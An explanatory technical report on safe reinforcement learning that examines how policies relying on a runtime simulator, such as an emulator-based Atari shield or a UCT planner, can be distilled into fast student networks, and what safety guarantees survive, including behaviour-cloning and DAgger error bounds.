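# Removing Runtime Dependence on a Simulator in Safe Reinforcement Learning through Policy Distillation

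## Simulators at run time, and what distillation replaces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the program must keep to while it collects reward, such as a minimum distance between a self-driving car and the vehicle in front.

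Some safe systems stay within their limits by running a simulator before every action. A simulator is any program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, such as a game emulator, a physics engine or a short set of equations. The system tries an action in the simulator, examines the result, and only then acts in its real task. This can work very well, but the system needs the simulator for as long as it operates. Policy distillation can remove this dependence. Engineers train a second policy (the student), usually a neural network, to reproduce the behavior of the whole original system (the teacher), including its simulator. They then run the student by itself. The student is usually much faster and needs much less computation, but it may not be safe, because no component tests its actions before they take effect.

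### Policies, costs and limits

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant. A drone's state, for example, needs to include velocity as well as position. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

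A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a threshold d. The cost might be 1 in any unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The most common safety constraint limits the expected total over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this version to total cost having the same structure as total reward, so that methods for handling one carry over to the other. A per-step rule is much stricter, requiring c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step with probability 1. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) matches limits on totals to quantities such as energy consumption, and per-step rules to avoiding accidents and damage. Kushwaha and colleagues' per-step examples include a drone's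 altitude corridor and the torque limit on a robot arm, where going over once can ruin the hardware.

A policy can satisfy a constraint on average violations and still break a per-step rule. Suppose a drone makes 1,000 decisions per flight, and the constraint allows an average of one step per flight below the minimum altitude, without discounting. Policy A spends one step below the minimum on every flight. Policy B has no violations on 99 out of 100 flights, but spends 100 steps below the minimum on the other. Both average one violating step per flight, so both satisfy the constraint, but both break the per-step rule. The chance that a given flight contains a violation is 100% for A and 1% for B.

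Researchers also limit that chance directly, the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cost, although a strict enough cost limit can imply it. A cost limit can do this because, as Wachi and colleagues set out, the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Capping the expected number at 0.01 therefore keeps the drone's chance of a bad flight to at most 1%. But the cap also rejects policy B, even though its 1% chance of a bad flight is within that limit.

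### Three uses of a simulator

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software that implements an environment's dynamics and in which actions have no real consequences. This allows a program to run many copies of the simulator in parallel, reset a copy to any state, and sample several outcomes of the same action from the same state, none of which the real world allows.

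The most familiar use of a simulator is training. Mestres and colleagues trained control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then moved them to the hardware without further learning. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, trained a cautious "guide" policy in a controlled environment because unsafe behaviour there does no harm. In both cases, the simulator is used only before the policy starts its real task.

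Engineers also use the simulator later, to test the policy before release. They freeze the policy, run it through many simulated episodes, and count the violations. They may repeat this after every software change, but the policy does not use the simulator at run time.

The third use creates the dependence: deciding each action at run time, when the trained system acts in its real task. Some systems plan by simulating many possible futures and taking the action that leads to the best one. *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) did this with an Atari emulator. Other systems let a learned policy propose an action, then apply a runtime check, which is any component that tests or corrects the proposal before execution.

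*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes such a check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 when the check has verified action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. One way to compute it is to predict every state the system could reach after the action, follow those states forward to some horizon, and confirm that all of them stay inside the safe set and finish somewhere safe. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never pass an unsafe one. After a rejection, a shield blocks the action or replaces it with a safe one, while a safety filter searches for the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

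Many systems use simulators in all of these ways at once. Removing the runtime dependence means that the deployed policy no longer needs a simulator to choose its next action. Developers can still train and test the policy in simulation.

### What runtime use demands

Speed is the obvious demand. Suppose, with invented but unremarkable numbers, that a robot must choose an action every 50 milliseconds. Before each choice its program compares 64 candidate actions, simulates 40 steps ahead for each of them (two seconds of robot time), and needs 0.1 ms per simulated step:

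64 candidates × 40 steps × 0.1 ms = 256 ms

That is five times the control period. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel half a metre before the computation finished. Eight processor cores with eight candidates each would bring the time down to 32 ms, which fits within the control period but keeps eight onboard cores busy. If the surroundings are uncertain and each candidate needs ten sampled futures instead of one, the eight cores take 320 ms, which is again too long. Extra cores also cannot shorten a single rollout (one simulated run forward), because each step needs the result of the step before, so any design here takes at least 4 ms. Such time limits affect how engineers build checks. Where working out the set of safe actions online takes too long, Krasowski and colleagues regard a fixed failsafe controller as the only feasible source of replacement actions.

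The simulator must also be able to start from the current state. A simulator that can only start from a fixed initial state works for training but can't help decide what to do now. Resetting a game emulator to the current state is easy because the program can copy the machine's memory. Resetting a physics engine requires the position and velocity of every moving part, and often the contacts between them.

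Outside games, a simulator must be given the current state before a rollout can begin. A robot has to estimate that state from its cameras and joint sensors. The framework of Krasowski and colleagues assumes a fully observable state, measured with bounded precision. Any error in the estimate affects every simulated rollout, so a check may approve an action for a position the robot does not occupy.

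A hard guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. The model need not be detailed, but it must be what Krasowski and colleagues call conformant, meaning that its predictions cover everything the real system might do, including the effects of random disturbances and of what the designers don't know about the system. A coarse model can achieve this by predicting wide ranges, but the check then rejects more actions. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that provably safe methods do not apply where nobody can build a conformant model.

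### Copying the teacher

The term policy distillation comes from *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015), which used the method to shrink neural networks that already played Atari games without a simulator. Over ten games, student networks with a fifteenth of the parameters scored about as well as the original networks, their teachers. The same method applies when the teacher is a planner or a policy with a runtime check, since the student needs only examples of what the teacher does.

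The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Engineers run the teacher with its simulator through many episodes. At each step they record the state, or whatever sensor readings the student will have, together with the action the teacher took. If the teacher contains a shield, they record the shield's output as the action. They then train the student by supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded input. After training, the student acts without the teacher or its simulator.

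A student can be trained to predict the teacher's action in several ways. The teachers in the Atari work assigned each possible action a value, the reward they expected to follow from it, and Rusu and colleagues compared three training objectives. On the game Breakout, students that learned to match the values by squared error reached only 34% of the teacher's score. Students that learned to name the teacher's single best action reached 78%, and students that matched the teacher's relative preferences over all actions, after a step that sharpened the differences, reached 95%. Squared-error training did reduce the error, but in many states the best action's value was only slightly higher than the others, so a small average error was enough to change the ranking. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) found more generally that subtle differences between versions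 of distillation can change both the performance and the objective being optimised. A low copying error is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. It could be even weaker evidence of safety, because a small steering error matters little in an empty car park but can cause a collision beside a wall.

*Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) distinguishes online distillation, in which the student learns while the teacher is still improving, from offline distillation, in which the teacher has finished training and no longer changes. A teacher whose safety comes from a fixed check or planner fits offline distillation most naturally.

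Behaviour cloning trains the student only on states the teacher visited. Once the student acts for itself, its small mistakes carry it to other states, where it has no examples and is more likely to make another mistake. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the student meets is called distribution shift, and more data of the same kind does not fix it. Coverage is the extent to which the training data includes the states the student will visit. A very competent teacher can give poor coverage because it never enters the difficult states that the student's mistakes lead to.

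*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows in two video games that a student trained only on its teacher's demonstrations may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. In a kart racing game, the student learned to steer from a human's laps. Additional laps brought no improvement, because they were nearly all alike and none contained a recovery from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planner that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact effects of future actions, while the student saw only features of the screen image. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the student had no examples of being pressed against one. The student often ended up in that position and stayed there.

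Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts with a round of plain behaviour cloning. In the second round the student acts, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action it would have taken there. Engineers add these pairs to the old data and train a new student on the whole collection, then repeat the process for as many rounds as is practical. In some versions the teacher takes a shrinking share of the actions in early rounds, so that a clumsy first student does not fill the data with useless states. This helped slightly in Mario, where the best mixed version covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage, against 2,980 without mixing, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues suspect that the unmixed version collected too many examples of Mario stuck in the same spot. On the kart track, DAgger produced a policy after 15 rounds that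 never fell off.

The Mario student is also an early example of a distilled policy replacing a planner at run time. It played from the screen, without a planner or simulated futures, but every round of its training required the planner, as is usually the case. Behaviour cloning can sometimes use old recordings of a teacher, but DAgger needs the teacher's action in states that cannot be listed in advance. If the teacher relies on a simulator, the simulator must be set to each of those states. DAgger also lets a half-trained student act, which is a good reason to run the training rounds in simulation when the student would otherwise control a physical machine.

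Distillation relaxes the deadline for planning because the planner can label states offline. At 256 ms per decision, the invented robot's planner could label a million states in about three days on one core. The simulator must still be accurate, since a teacher that uses an inaccurate model will produce wrong labels and the student will copy them. Distillation also makes the system slightly harder to update. If the robot starts to carry a heavier load, engineers can change the mass in a runtime simulator within seconds, whereas a student that does not take the mass as an input needs new labels and new training.

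### How strong a safety claim can be

A teacher's safety argument usually covers the system with its check in place, so the student needs its own argument. The arguments available for the student differ greatly in strength.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every state in a set, however rare. Krasowski and colleagues give the standard form for runtime checks. A state is provably safe if the check can verify at least one action there, and the check verifies an action only if every state it might lead to is also provably safe. By induction over time steps, a system that starts in a provably safe state and takes only verified actions always has another one available and stays safe to the end of the episode. The proof assumes that the model is conformant and that the system actually takes verified actions. Distillation no longer ensures the second condition, because nothing forces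 the student to choose a verified action.

A weaker claim is a probability bound under assumptions, such as "the system stays in the safe set for a whole episode with probability at least 99%, provided the disturbances follow this distribution". Mestres and colleagues prove a bound of this type for training. With high probability, every successive version of the policy violates its safety constraint by no more than a stated margin, which shrinks as the algorithm uses more simulated or real episodes per update. They assume, among other things, that the constraint varies smoothly with the policy's parameters and that the update problem always has a solution. The bound also requires more episodes as the number of parameters grows, which is a problem for neural networks because they have many parameters. They acknowledge that their robot experiments did not meet some of the assumptions, so the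 successful hardware runs are separate evidence that the theorem does not cover.

Testing can put a statistical bound on a policy's violation rate without a model of the dynamics. Suppose a student completes 300 independent test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1% per episode, it would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million episodes without a violation. The bound applies to the policy as tested and to conditions like those of the test, so if the episodes ran in a simulator, it is a bound on failures in that simulator.

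The weakest claim is an observed rate without a bound. For example, "Never fell off the track after 15 rounds" describes only the laps the kart drove and does not limit how often it might fall on others. Ross and colleagues plot confidence intervals around the average number of falls, which many papers do not, but those intervals do not support the word "never". Observed rates are still useful, and they are often the only evidence of how a student performs on real hardware.

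Yang and colleagues prove that a guide policy that is safe in the training environment remains safe in the real task, provided the two share the dynamics that matter for safety and the real task's cost threshold is no stricter. Their theorem defines "safe" as having an expected total cost below a threshold, and they point out that this constraint allows a few unsafe actions in an episode. That may be acceptable for an energy budget. But for a robot arm that breaks the first time it exceeds its torque limit, a proof of this kind would be less useful than a good statistical bound on the chance of exceeding the limit even once.

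## Searching the Atari emulator before each action

An Atari emulator is close to an ideal runtime simulator. A game's complete state is only 128 bytes of memory plus a few registers and timers, so it can be saved and restored before every action. The emulator's predictions have no modelling error because the same program runs the game. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used these advantages in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) to build a shield for already trained game-playing networks. They call it a bounded-prescience shield because it looks a fixed number of steps ahead.

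### Labelling unsafe states

The shield needs a definition of "unsafe" that a program can evaluate. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for 30 games, each with a labelling function that marks any state as safe or unsafe. Interpreting the console's memory proved difficult, so the functions use the number of lives, the score, the screen image and the history of actions. For most "don't die" properties, a drop in the life counter is enough. In Boxing, a player loses points only by taking hits, and 100 hits are a knockout, so the function adds up the lost points and marks the state as unsafe at −100. In Assault, overheating the gun costs a life just as an enemy hit does, so the function checks the screen's pixels to tell the two apart. Functions that read pixels took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes. If a function labels an unsafe state as safe, the shield won't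 stop the agent from entering it.

The properties differ greatly in difficulty. Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if the player can always avoid a violation by acting at most 10 frames before it happens. Overheating in Assault is shallow, because the player only has to stop firing. They call a property minimal if a player that violates it cannot reach 10% of a human reference score. For example, Bowling:no-hit is minimal, and any throw that misses all the pins violates it. Other properties require near-perfect play, such as Bowling:no-strike, which the player violates by failing to score a strike. Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of properties is highly subjective.

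They first tested seven trained agents without a shield. For each game, they created 30 starting conditions by letting the game run for different numbers of steps before the agent took over. The game and the agent are deterministic after that point, so each starting condition leads to exactly one game, and 30 runs visit every state the agent can reach from those starts. An agent satisfies a property only if none of the 30 games contains an unsafe state. This result is exact, but only for those 30 starts, whereas the 300 random test episodes in the previous section gave a statistical bound. It would not be exact if the emulator added randomness during play, as some Atari benchmarks do by repeating the previous action 25% of the time.

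Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property passed. All seven agents violated the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. Some of the failures were on easy properties. For example, every agent overheated its gun in Assault. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (the correlation was 0.69), but none of the training algorithms reached a safety score of 50%. In most combinations, either all 30 games were safe or none were. These counts seem to contradict the paper's closing suggestion that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time.

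### How the shield chooses an action

The shield looks H steps ahead. A path of H steps is safe if the labelling function marks every state on it as safe. A policy π satisfies bounded safety with bound H if, in every state s, at least one of these conditions holds:

- π(s) is the first action of some safe path of H steps from s;
- no safe path of H steps from s exists.

An action therefore needs only one safe continuation. This is enough in a deterministic game because the shield will also control the later actions, and can follow the path it has found. (The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule, under which every continuation must be safe, but the formal definition and the algorithm use the weaker one.)

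Before each action, the program saves the emulator's state and simulates H steps of the agent's own play. If it finds no unsafe state, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program rolls the emulator back and tries other paths. It then takes the action that the agent rates highest among those that begin a safe path. In Freeway, where the player guides a bird across a busy road, the program blocks "up" when it would put the bird in front of a car. The program also stores unsafe paths from one decision to the next so that it doesn't search them again.

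If every available path leads to a violation within H steps, the shield takes the agent's original action, since no other action would prevent the violation. The policy still satisfies bounded safety in this case because of the second condition of the definition. A policy can therefore satisfy bounded safety for a whole game even if it loses every life.

The shield can get into such a state because it does not check where a safe path ends. Krasowski and colleagues describe stricter runtime checks, which approve an action only if another approved action will be available afterwards. Under bounded safety, a five-step path could end one step before an unavoidable crash. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a robot beside a conveyor belt that leads into acid. If the robot can look only two squares ahead, it steps onto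 the belt because the acid is out of range, and by the time the acid comes within range, the robot cannot get off. The paper's own shield replaces the emulator with a learned model and adds a network that estimates danger beyond the end of the search.

### What five steps of foresight fixed

Giacobbe and colleagues report detailed results for two shielded agents, DQN and IQN, both with a bound of 5 steps. DQN (deep Q-network) was an early neural network that learned to play Atari games from screen images. IQN, a later, related agent, played the most games safely of any agent before shielding. With the shield and no further training, both agents satisfied every shallow property from all 30 starting conditions. They also satisfied some harder properties, mainly those that an agent had already satisfied in most of its games without the shield.

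Many other properties had 0% safe games both with and without the shield (26 of the 43 for DQN and 21 for IQN). Giacobbe and colleagues also published a shorter version of the study, with 42 properties and six agents, which shows a similar pattern. With the shield, every agent satisfied all the shallow properties, but the number of properties that no agent satisfied fell only from 24 to 22.

The shield may have reduced violations even where the result is 0%, because a game counts as safe only if it contains no violations. An agent that lost one life per game instead of three would still be at 0%. This is the right measure for a rule that must never be broken, but it doesn't capture partial improvements.

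The shielded agents scored only marginally higher on average. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest this may be one reason ordinary training doesn't remove the violations, because an agent that learns from score has little to gain by avoiding them.

### The cost of looking ahead

If n actions are available at every step, the shield may have to examine up to n^H paths. An Atari joystick allows up to 18 actions, so with a bound of 5 steps the worst case is

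18⁵ = 1,889,568 paths

Many of these paths share their first moves, so a search that saves the intermediate states would need 18 + 18² + 18³ + 18⁴ + 18⁵ = 2,000,718 emulator steps. At 0.1 ms per step, the invented figure from the previous section, choosing one action would take about 200 seconds in a game that displays 60 frames per second. Searching six steps ahead would take about an hour.

The search usually takes far less time because the agent's own play is safe for the next few steps in most states. The shield then simulates only one path of five steps, which takes half a millisecond at the same invented speed, plus the time the agent's network needs to choose its actions along the way. If that path is unsafe, the search can stop at the first safe alternative, and it can abandon any path as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The worst case arises only when no safe path exists and most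 of the violations come at the last step, so the shield's slowest decisions tend to come in the most dangerous states. An emulator can pause the game while the search runs, but a moving robot keeps moving, so its engineers would have to plan for something close to the worst case.

This method cannot enforce Bowling:no-hit. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins, but the shield looks only five steps ahead, so it approves bad throws. By the time the miss is within five steps, every path contains it, and the shield falls back on the agent's original action. A larger bound doesn't help because there would be too many paths to search. Even if each step covered four frames, so that 200 frames took only 50 steps, and the player had only two choices at each step, there would be 2⁵⁰ paths, or about a million billion.

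### Copying a slow planner into a fast network

A planner can look much further ahead if it samples paths instead of trying them all. Guo and colleagues used one such planner, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), as the teacher for a network that could play Atari games in real time.

UCT simulates one trajectory after another from the current state of the emulator. At each step it adds two numbers for every available action and follows the action with the highest total. One number is the average discounted reward that earlier trajectories collected after taking that action. The other is an exploration bonus:

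√( log n(s, d) / n(s, a, d) )

Here n(s, d) is the number of earlier visits to state s at depth d, and n(s, a, d) is the number of times the search chose action a there. The bonus is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so the search keeps returning to them. After the last trajectory, the planner takes the action with the highest average reward at the current state.

For most games, Guo and colleagues used 10,000 trajectories of up to 300 steps each, or up to 3 million emulator steps per decision. They needed only 500 trajectories for Pong, and raised the limit to 400 steps for Enduro, a racing game whose rewards come later. The planner took seconds to choose an action, and the network took about 10⁻⁴ seconds. The planner also had access to the game's internal state, while the network saw only the last four screen images, in greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels.

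Sampling makes it feasible to search to this depth, but unlike an exhaustive search, it can't establish that no safe path exists. Even if 10,000 sampled trajectories all end in a crash, the planner may have missed a safe one.

Guo and colleagues trained three versions of the student. For the regression version, the planner played each game 800 times, and the network learned to predict the planner's value for every action. Those runs took a few days per game on a multicore computer. The classification version also used 800 planner runs per game, but the network learned to predict only the action the planner chose.

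Guo and colleagues point out that the interleaved version was a special case of DAgger. The planner played the first 200 games. The student, again a classifier, played the other 600 in batches of 200, choosing 5% of its actions at random for variety. The planner supplied the labels for these games too.

The table gives the average scores. Every player, including the planner, made a random move 5% of the time.

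| Game | DQN | Regression student | Classification student | Interleaved student | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 2,405 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 143 | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 566 | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 12,755 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,024 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
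| Space Invaders | 581 | 441 | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

The classification and interleaved students beat DQN, the best real-time player of the time, in every game except Pong, where all the scores were close to the maximum of 21. The students did not match the planner that taught them. The interleaved student earned 90% of the planner's score in Pong and 83% in Seaquest, but only 28% in Space Invaders. A later paper, *Improving width-based planning with compact policies* (2018), found a similar gap with a different planner. A network trained on that planner's decisions helped guide the search, but performed worse than the planner when it played alone.

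Comparing the classification and interleaved students gives good evidence about distribution shift. Both learned from 800 games labeled with the planner's choices, so they differed mainly in which states the data contained. The interleaved student scored 23% higher in Breakout, 19% higher in Seaquest, 14% higher in Q*bert and 8% higher in Enduro, with little difference in the other three games. When Guo and colleagues doubled the Enduro data to 1,600 games, the classification student improved by 23 points, from 558 to 581, and the interleaved student by 69, from 601 to 670. As on the kart track, more of the teacher's games helped only a little. The evidence is indirect, as Guo and colleagues say, because it comes from the scores.

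Much newer systems still use the method. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), a paper on robot air hockey, trained students played 20,000 episodes for each type of network, and the teacher then labelled every step with the action it would have taken. New students learned from scratch on these labels.

Guo and colleagues also tested their students without the 5% random moves, and the scores rose in every game. In Breakout, the interleaved student's score rose from 215 to 380, so the random moves had reduced it by 43%. In Space Invaders, they had reduced it by only 3%. Random moves only roughly approximate copying errors, but the contrast suggests that the same error rate can be nearly harmless in one task and very harmful in another.

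The students also copied one of the planner's weaknesses. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but collecting them takes longer than the planner's search depth. The planner therefore never set out to rescue divers, and neither did the students. A student that copied the bounded-prescience shield perfectly would likewise fail to account for outcomes beyond the shield's search depth, and so would throw the bowling ball as badly as its teacher.

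Guo and colleagues reported scores but did not measure safety, and their planner had no safety constraint beyond the penalties in the game's reward. Their work shows that a network can retain much of the score benefit of emulator-based search, but not whether it would also avoid the states that Giacobbe and colleagues label as unsafe. A high score does not imply that it would, since the high-scoring agents in Giacobbe and colleagues' study violated most of the safety properties.

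### Copying the shield itself

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have distilled an emulator-based shield. The closest work is probably *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019), which uses Pommerman, a game in which players blow up walls and each other with bombs. A bomb explodes 10 steps after a player places it, and untrained agents often kill themselves with their own. Kartal and colleagues trained a network on several copies of the game in parallel. In at least one copy, a small tree search chose the actions, using about 100 simulated trajectories per decision, and the network learned to imitate those actions while also learning from reward. On a two-player version of the game, agents trained this way learned faster and reached better final policies than agents trained on reward alone. The trained network can play without the search.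 But the search was a weak planner that steered the agent away from immediate death, and it did not guarantee even the bounded safety of the Atari shield.

Another way to remove a shield is to train an agent with it and then switch it off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent relies too heavily on a shield that disappears suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that shrinks during training, so that the agent gradually experiences the penalties for its own bad actions. This makes sense when occasional violations during training are tolerable, as they are in an emulator.

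Distilling the Atari shield would be straightforward to set up, since the emulator can return to any state the student reaches and the shield can label it offline. Training the student well would be harder because the shield rarely intervenes. If it changes one decision in 1,000, a student that copied only the original agent would match the shielded agent 99.9% of the time but be no safer than the original. Engineers would need to give extra weight to the states where the shield intervened and measure the student's accuracy on those states separately. They should probably also leave out states with no safe path, because the shield repeats the agent's original action there and the student would learn it as if it were safe.

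Checking the student would be comparatively easy. It would be a deterministic network like the original agents, so engineers could run it without a shield from the same 30 starting conditions and see exactly which properties it satisfied.

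## How copying errors become safety violations

A student that copies a safe teacher will sometimes choose a different action, and one wrong action can change the rest of the episode. The added risk depends on the length of the episode, whether the system can recover from a mistake, and where mistakes occur. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the added risk.

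### One mistake in a thousand steps

Suppose the teacher is deterministic. Let e be the probability per step that the student would choose a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Engineers can estimate e without letting the student act, by running the teacher in new episodes and comparing the two choices in each state it visits.

Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same state and meet the same random events, such as gusts of wind. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. Their paths can separate only at a state on the teacher's path where the student chooses a different action. If an episode of T steps contains no such state, the two runs are identical, and the student violates a constraint only if the teacher does.

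The chance of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is Te. Therefore

P(student violates) ≤ P(teacher violates) + Te

With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound Te equals 1, which is true of any probability. So even a student that matches its teacher on 99.9% of steps gets no guarantee from this argument. For the bound to limit the added risk to 1%, e must be 0.00001, or one disagreement in 100,000 steps.

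The bound is pessimistic because it counts every disagreement as a violation, although in many frames of a game the joystick makes no difference. It also assumes that disagreements never share an episode. A student with e = 0.001 averages one disagreement per 1,000-step episode. If disagreements occur independently, about 63% of episodes contain at least one, but if they come in bursts of 100, only 1% of episodes do.

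A better measure is therefore the share of the teacher's episodes that contain any disagreement, which can replace Te in the bound. If 300 independent teacher episodes contain no disagreement, the share is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for 300 test episodes without a violation. This test doesn't require giving the student control.

### Why total cost can grow with T squared

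The Te bound counts a bad episode once, however bad it is. A constraint on total cost also depends on how long the violation lasts. If every unsafe step costs 1, a student that leaves the teacher's path and never returns could pay up to T. Multiplying this by the chance of leaving the path gives an added cost of at most

T × Te = T²e

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived this quadratic bound for behaviour cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. With e = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the bound allows an average of 10 extra unsafe steps per episode, even though at most 1% of episodes contain a disagreement. In the worst case, every step in that 1% of episodes would be unsafe.

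Ross and colleagues point out that such growth can happen, citing an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. In a sequence of two symbols, for instance, a wrong prediction could make all later ones wrong until another mistake reverses it. If the program makes one mistake per 1,000 items when given the correct previous item, the formula for this example gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 items when it relies on its own output.

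### Fitting whole episodes

The quadratic bound describes what can go wrong for a student with a given error per step, but it does not show that every kind of behaviour cloning needs much more data for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student by log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the teacher's action. Adding these penalties over an episode gives the penalty for the teacher's entire sequence of actions, so training fits the student to whole episodes.

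They show that the student's shortfall in reward is at most the range of the total reward, R, times the chance of any disagreement on the teacher's path. If an episode without a violation earns 1 and any other episode earns 0, then R = 1 and the shortfall is the added risk of a violation. Their result for a deterministic teacher and n recorded episodes then becomes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

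added violation risk ≤ 8 log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of different policies the student could represent. T does not appear, so longer episodes do not by themselves require more recordings. For a total cost that can reach T, the bound grows with T instead of T².

The required number of recordings can still be very large. A tiny network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible settings. With that number as |Π|, the formula requires about 8.9 million episodes to limit the added risk to 1% with 95% confidence. Counting settings is a crude way to measure a network's complexity, and Foster and colleagues also give results for infinite policy classes.

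A more basic limitation for distillation is that the student must be able to represent the teacher exactly. A small network probably cannot reproduce every decision a planner makes by simulating 10,000 trajectories, especially if it sees only the screen. The analysis also assumes that the student uses the same parameters at every step, as most networks do. A planner that samples its trajectories may also choose different actions in the same state, and the error then generally shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

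Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beam Rider. With rewards scaled to keep the total comparable, longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss of reward. The loss did grow with length in a language task of closing brackets in the correct order. They attribute this to the longer task requiring a more complicated teacher. In all these tests the student had the same network architecture as the teacher, so it could represent the teacher exactly. The tests are good evidence that long episodes need not ruin a student under that condition, but they measured reward, not safety violations.

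### What DAgger improves

DAgger trains the student on states that it reaches itself, so its theory uses the error rate on those states. Let e now be the student's chance of disagreeing with the teacher per step of its own episodes. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the student's added cost is at most

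uTe

The proof starts with an episode controlled entirely by the teacher and gives the student control of one more step at a time. Each added step raises the expected cost by at most the chance that the student disagrees with the teacher there, multiplied by u, the most extra cost one mistake can cause if the teacher acts afterwards. If u is 3, the student disagrees at a rate of e = 0.001, and an episode lasts T = 1,000 steps, the total added cost is at most uTe = 3, whereas the earlier bound of T²e gives 1,000. If one mistake can add a cost as large as T, the new bound is no better than the earlier one.

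The same argument bounds the probability of a violation if the first violation counts as 1 and later ones as 0. Then u is the largest increase in risk from one wrong action when the teacher controls the rest of the episode. If the teacher can keep the system safe with probability 99% after any single mistake, u is at most 0.01, and an error rate of 0.001 adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk over 1,000 steps. But u has to cover every state the student might reach, so if one of them is a cliff edge where a wrong step is always fatal and the right step is safe, u equals 1 and the bound is Te again.

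The guarantee for DAgger's training procedure is weaker than these formulas suggest. It requires roughly on the order of T rounds when each round has unlimited data, and T² when each round has only a few episodes. For T = 1,000, T² is on the order of a million rounds, whereas the kart experiment used about 15. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single, well-defined minimum, and neural networks do not meet that condition. Finally, the guarantee adds a constant to the bound, which more rounds would shrink. This constant hardly matters when the bounded quantity is in the hundreds, but it could make a bound on a probability useless.

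Foster and colleagues prove that when the student can represent the teacher and uses the same parameters at every step, no interactive method can improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss for every possible policy class. They also construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first move follows a complicated rule, but the correction after a bad first move is simple. DAgger has a very large advantage on this task because its student can get the first move wrong and learn the correction, while a cloned student has to learn the complicated rule. They call the example somewhat contrived, but copying a planner into a small network may be similar, because the student cannot reproduce every choice but can learn to recover. This would be consistent with the higher scores of Guo and colleagues' interleaved Atari student.

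DAgger's advantages depend on having a teacher that can label any state the student reaches and a place, usually a simulation, where the student can safely make mistakes. The labels must also be useful, and the student learns nothing about safety from labels for states where a crash is already unavoidable.

### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value in a range. If the teacher chooses 0.3127 and the student chooses 0.3128, that counts as a disagreement, even though the difference is probably harmless. Such disagreements happen at almost every step, so e is close to 1 and Te is useless even for short episodes.

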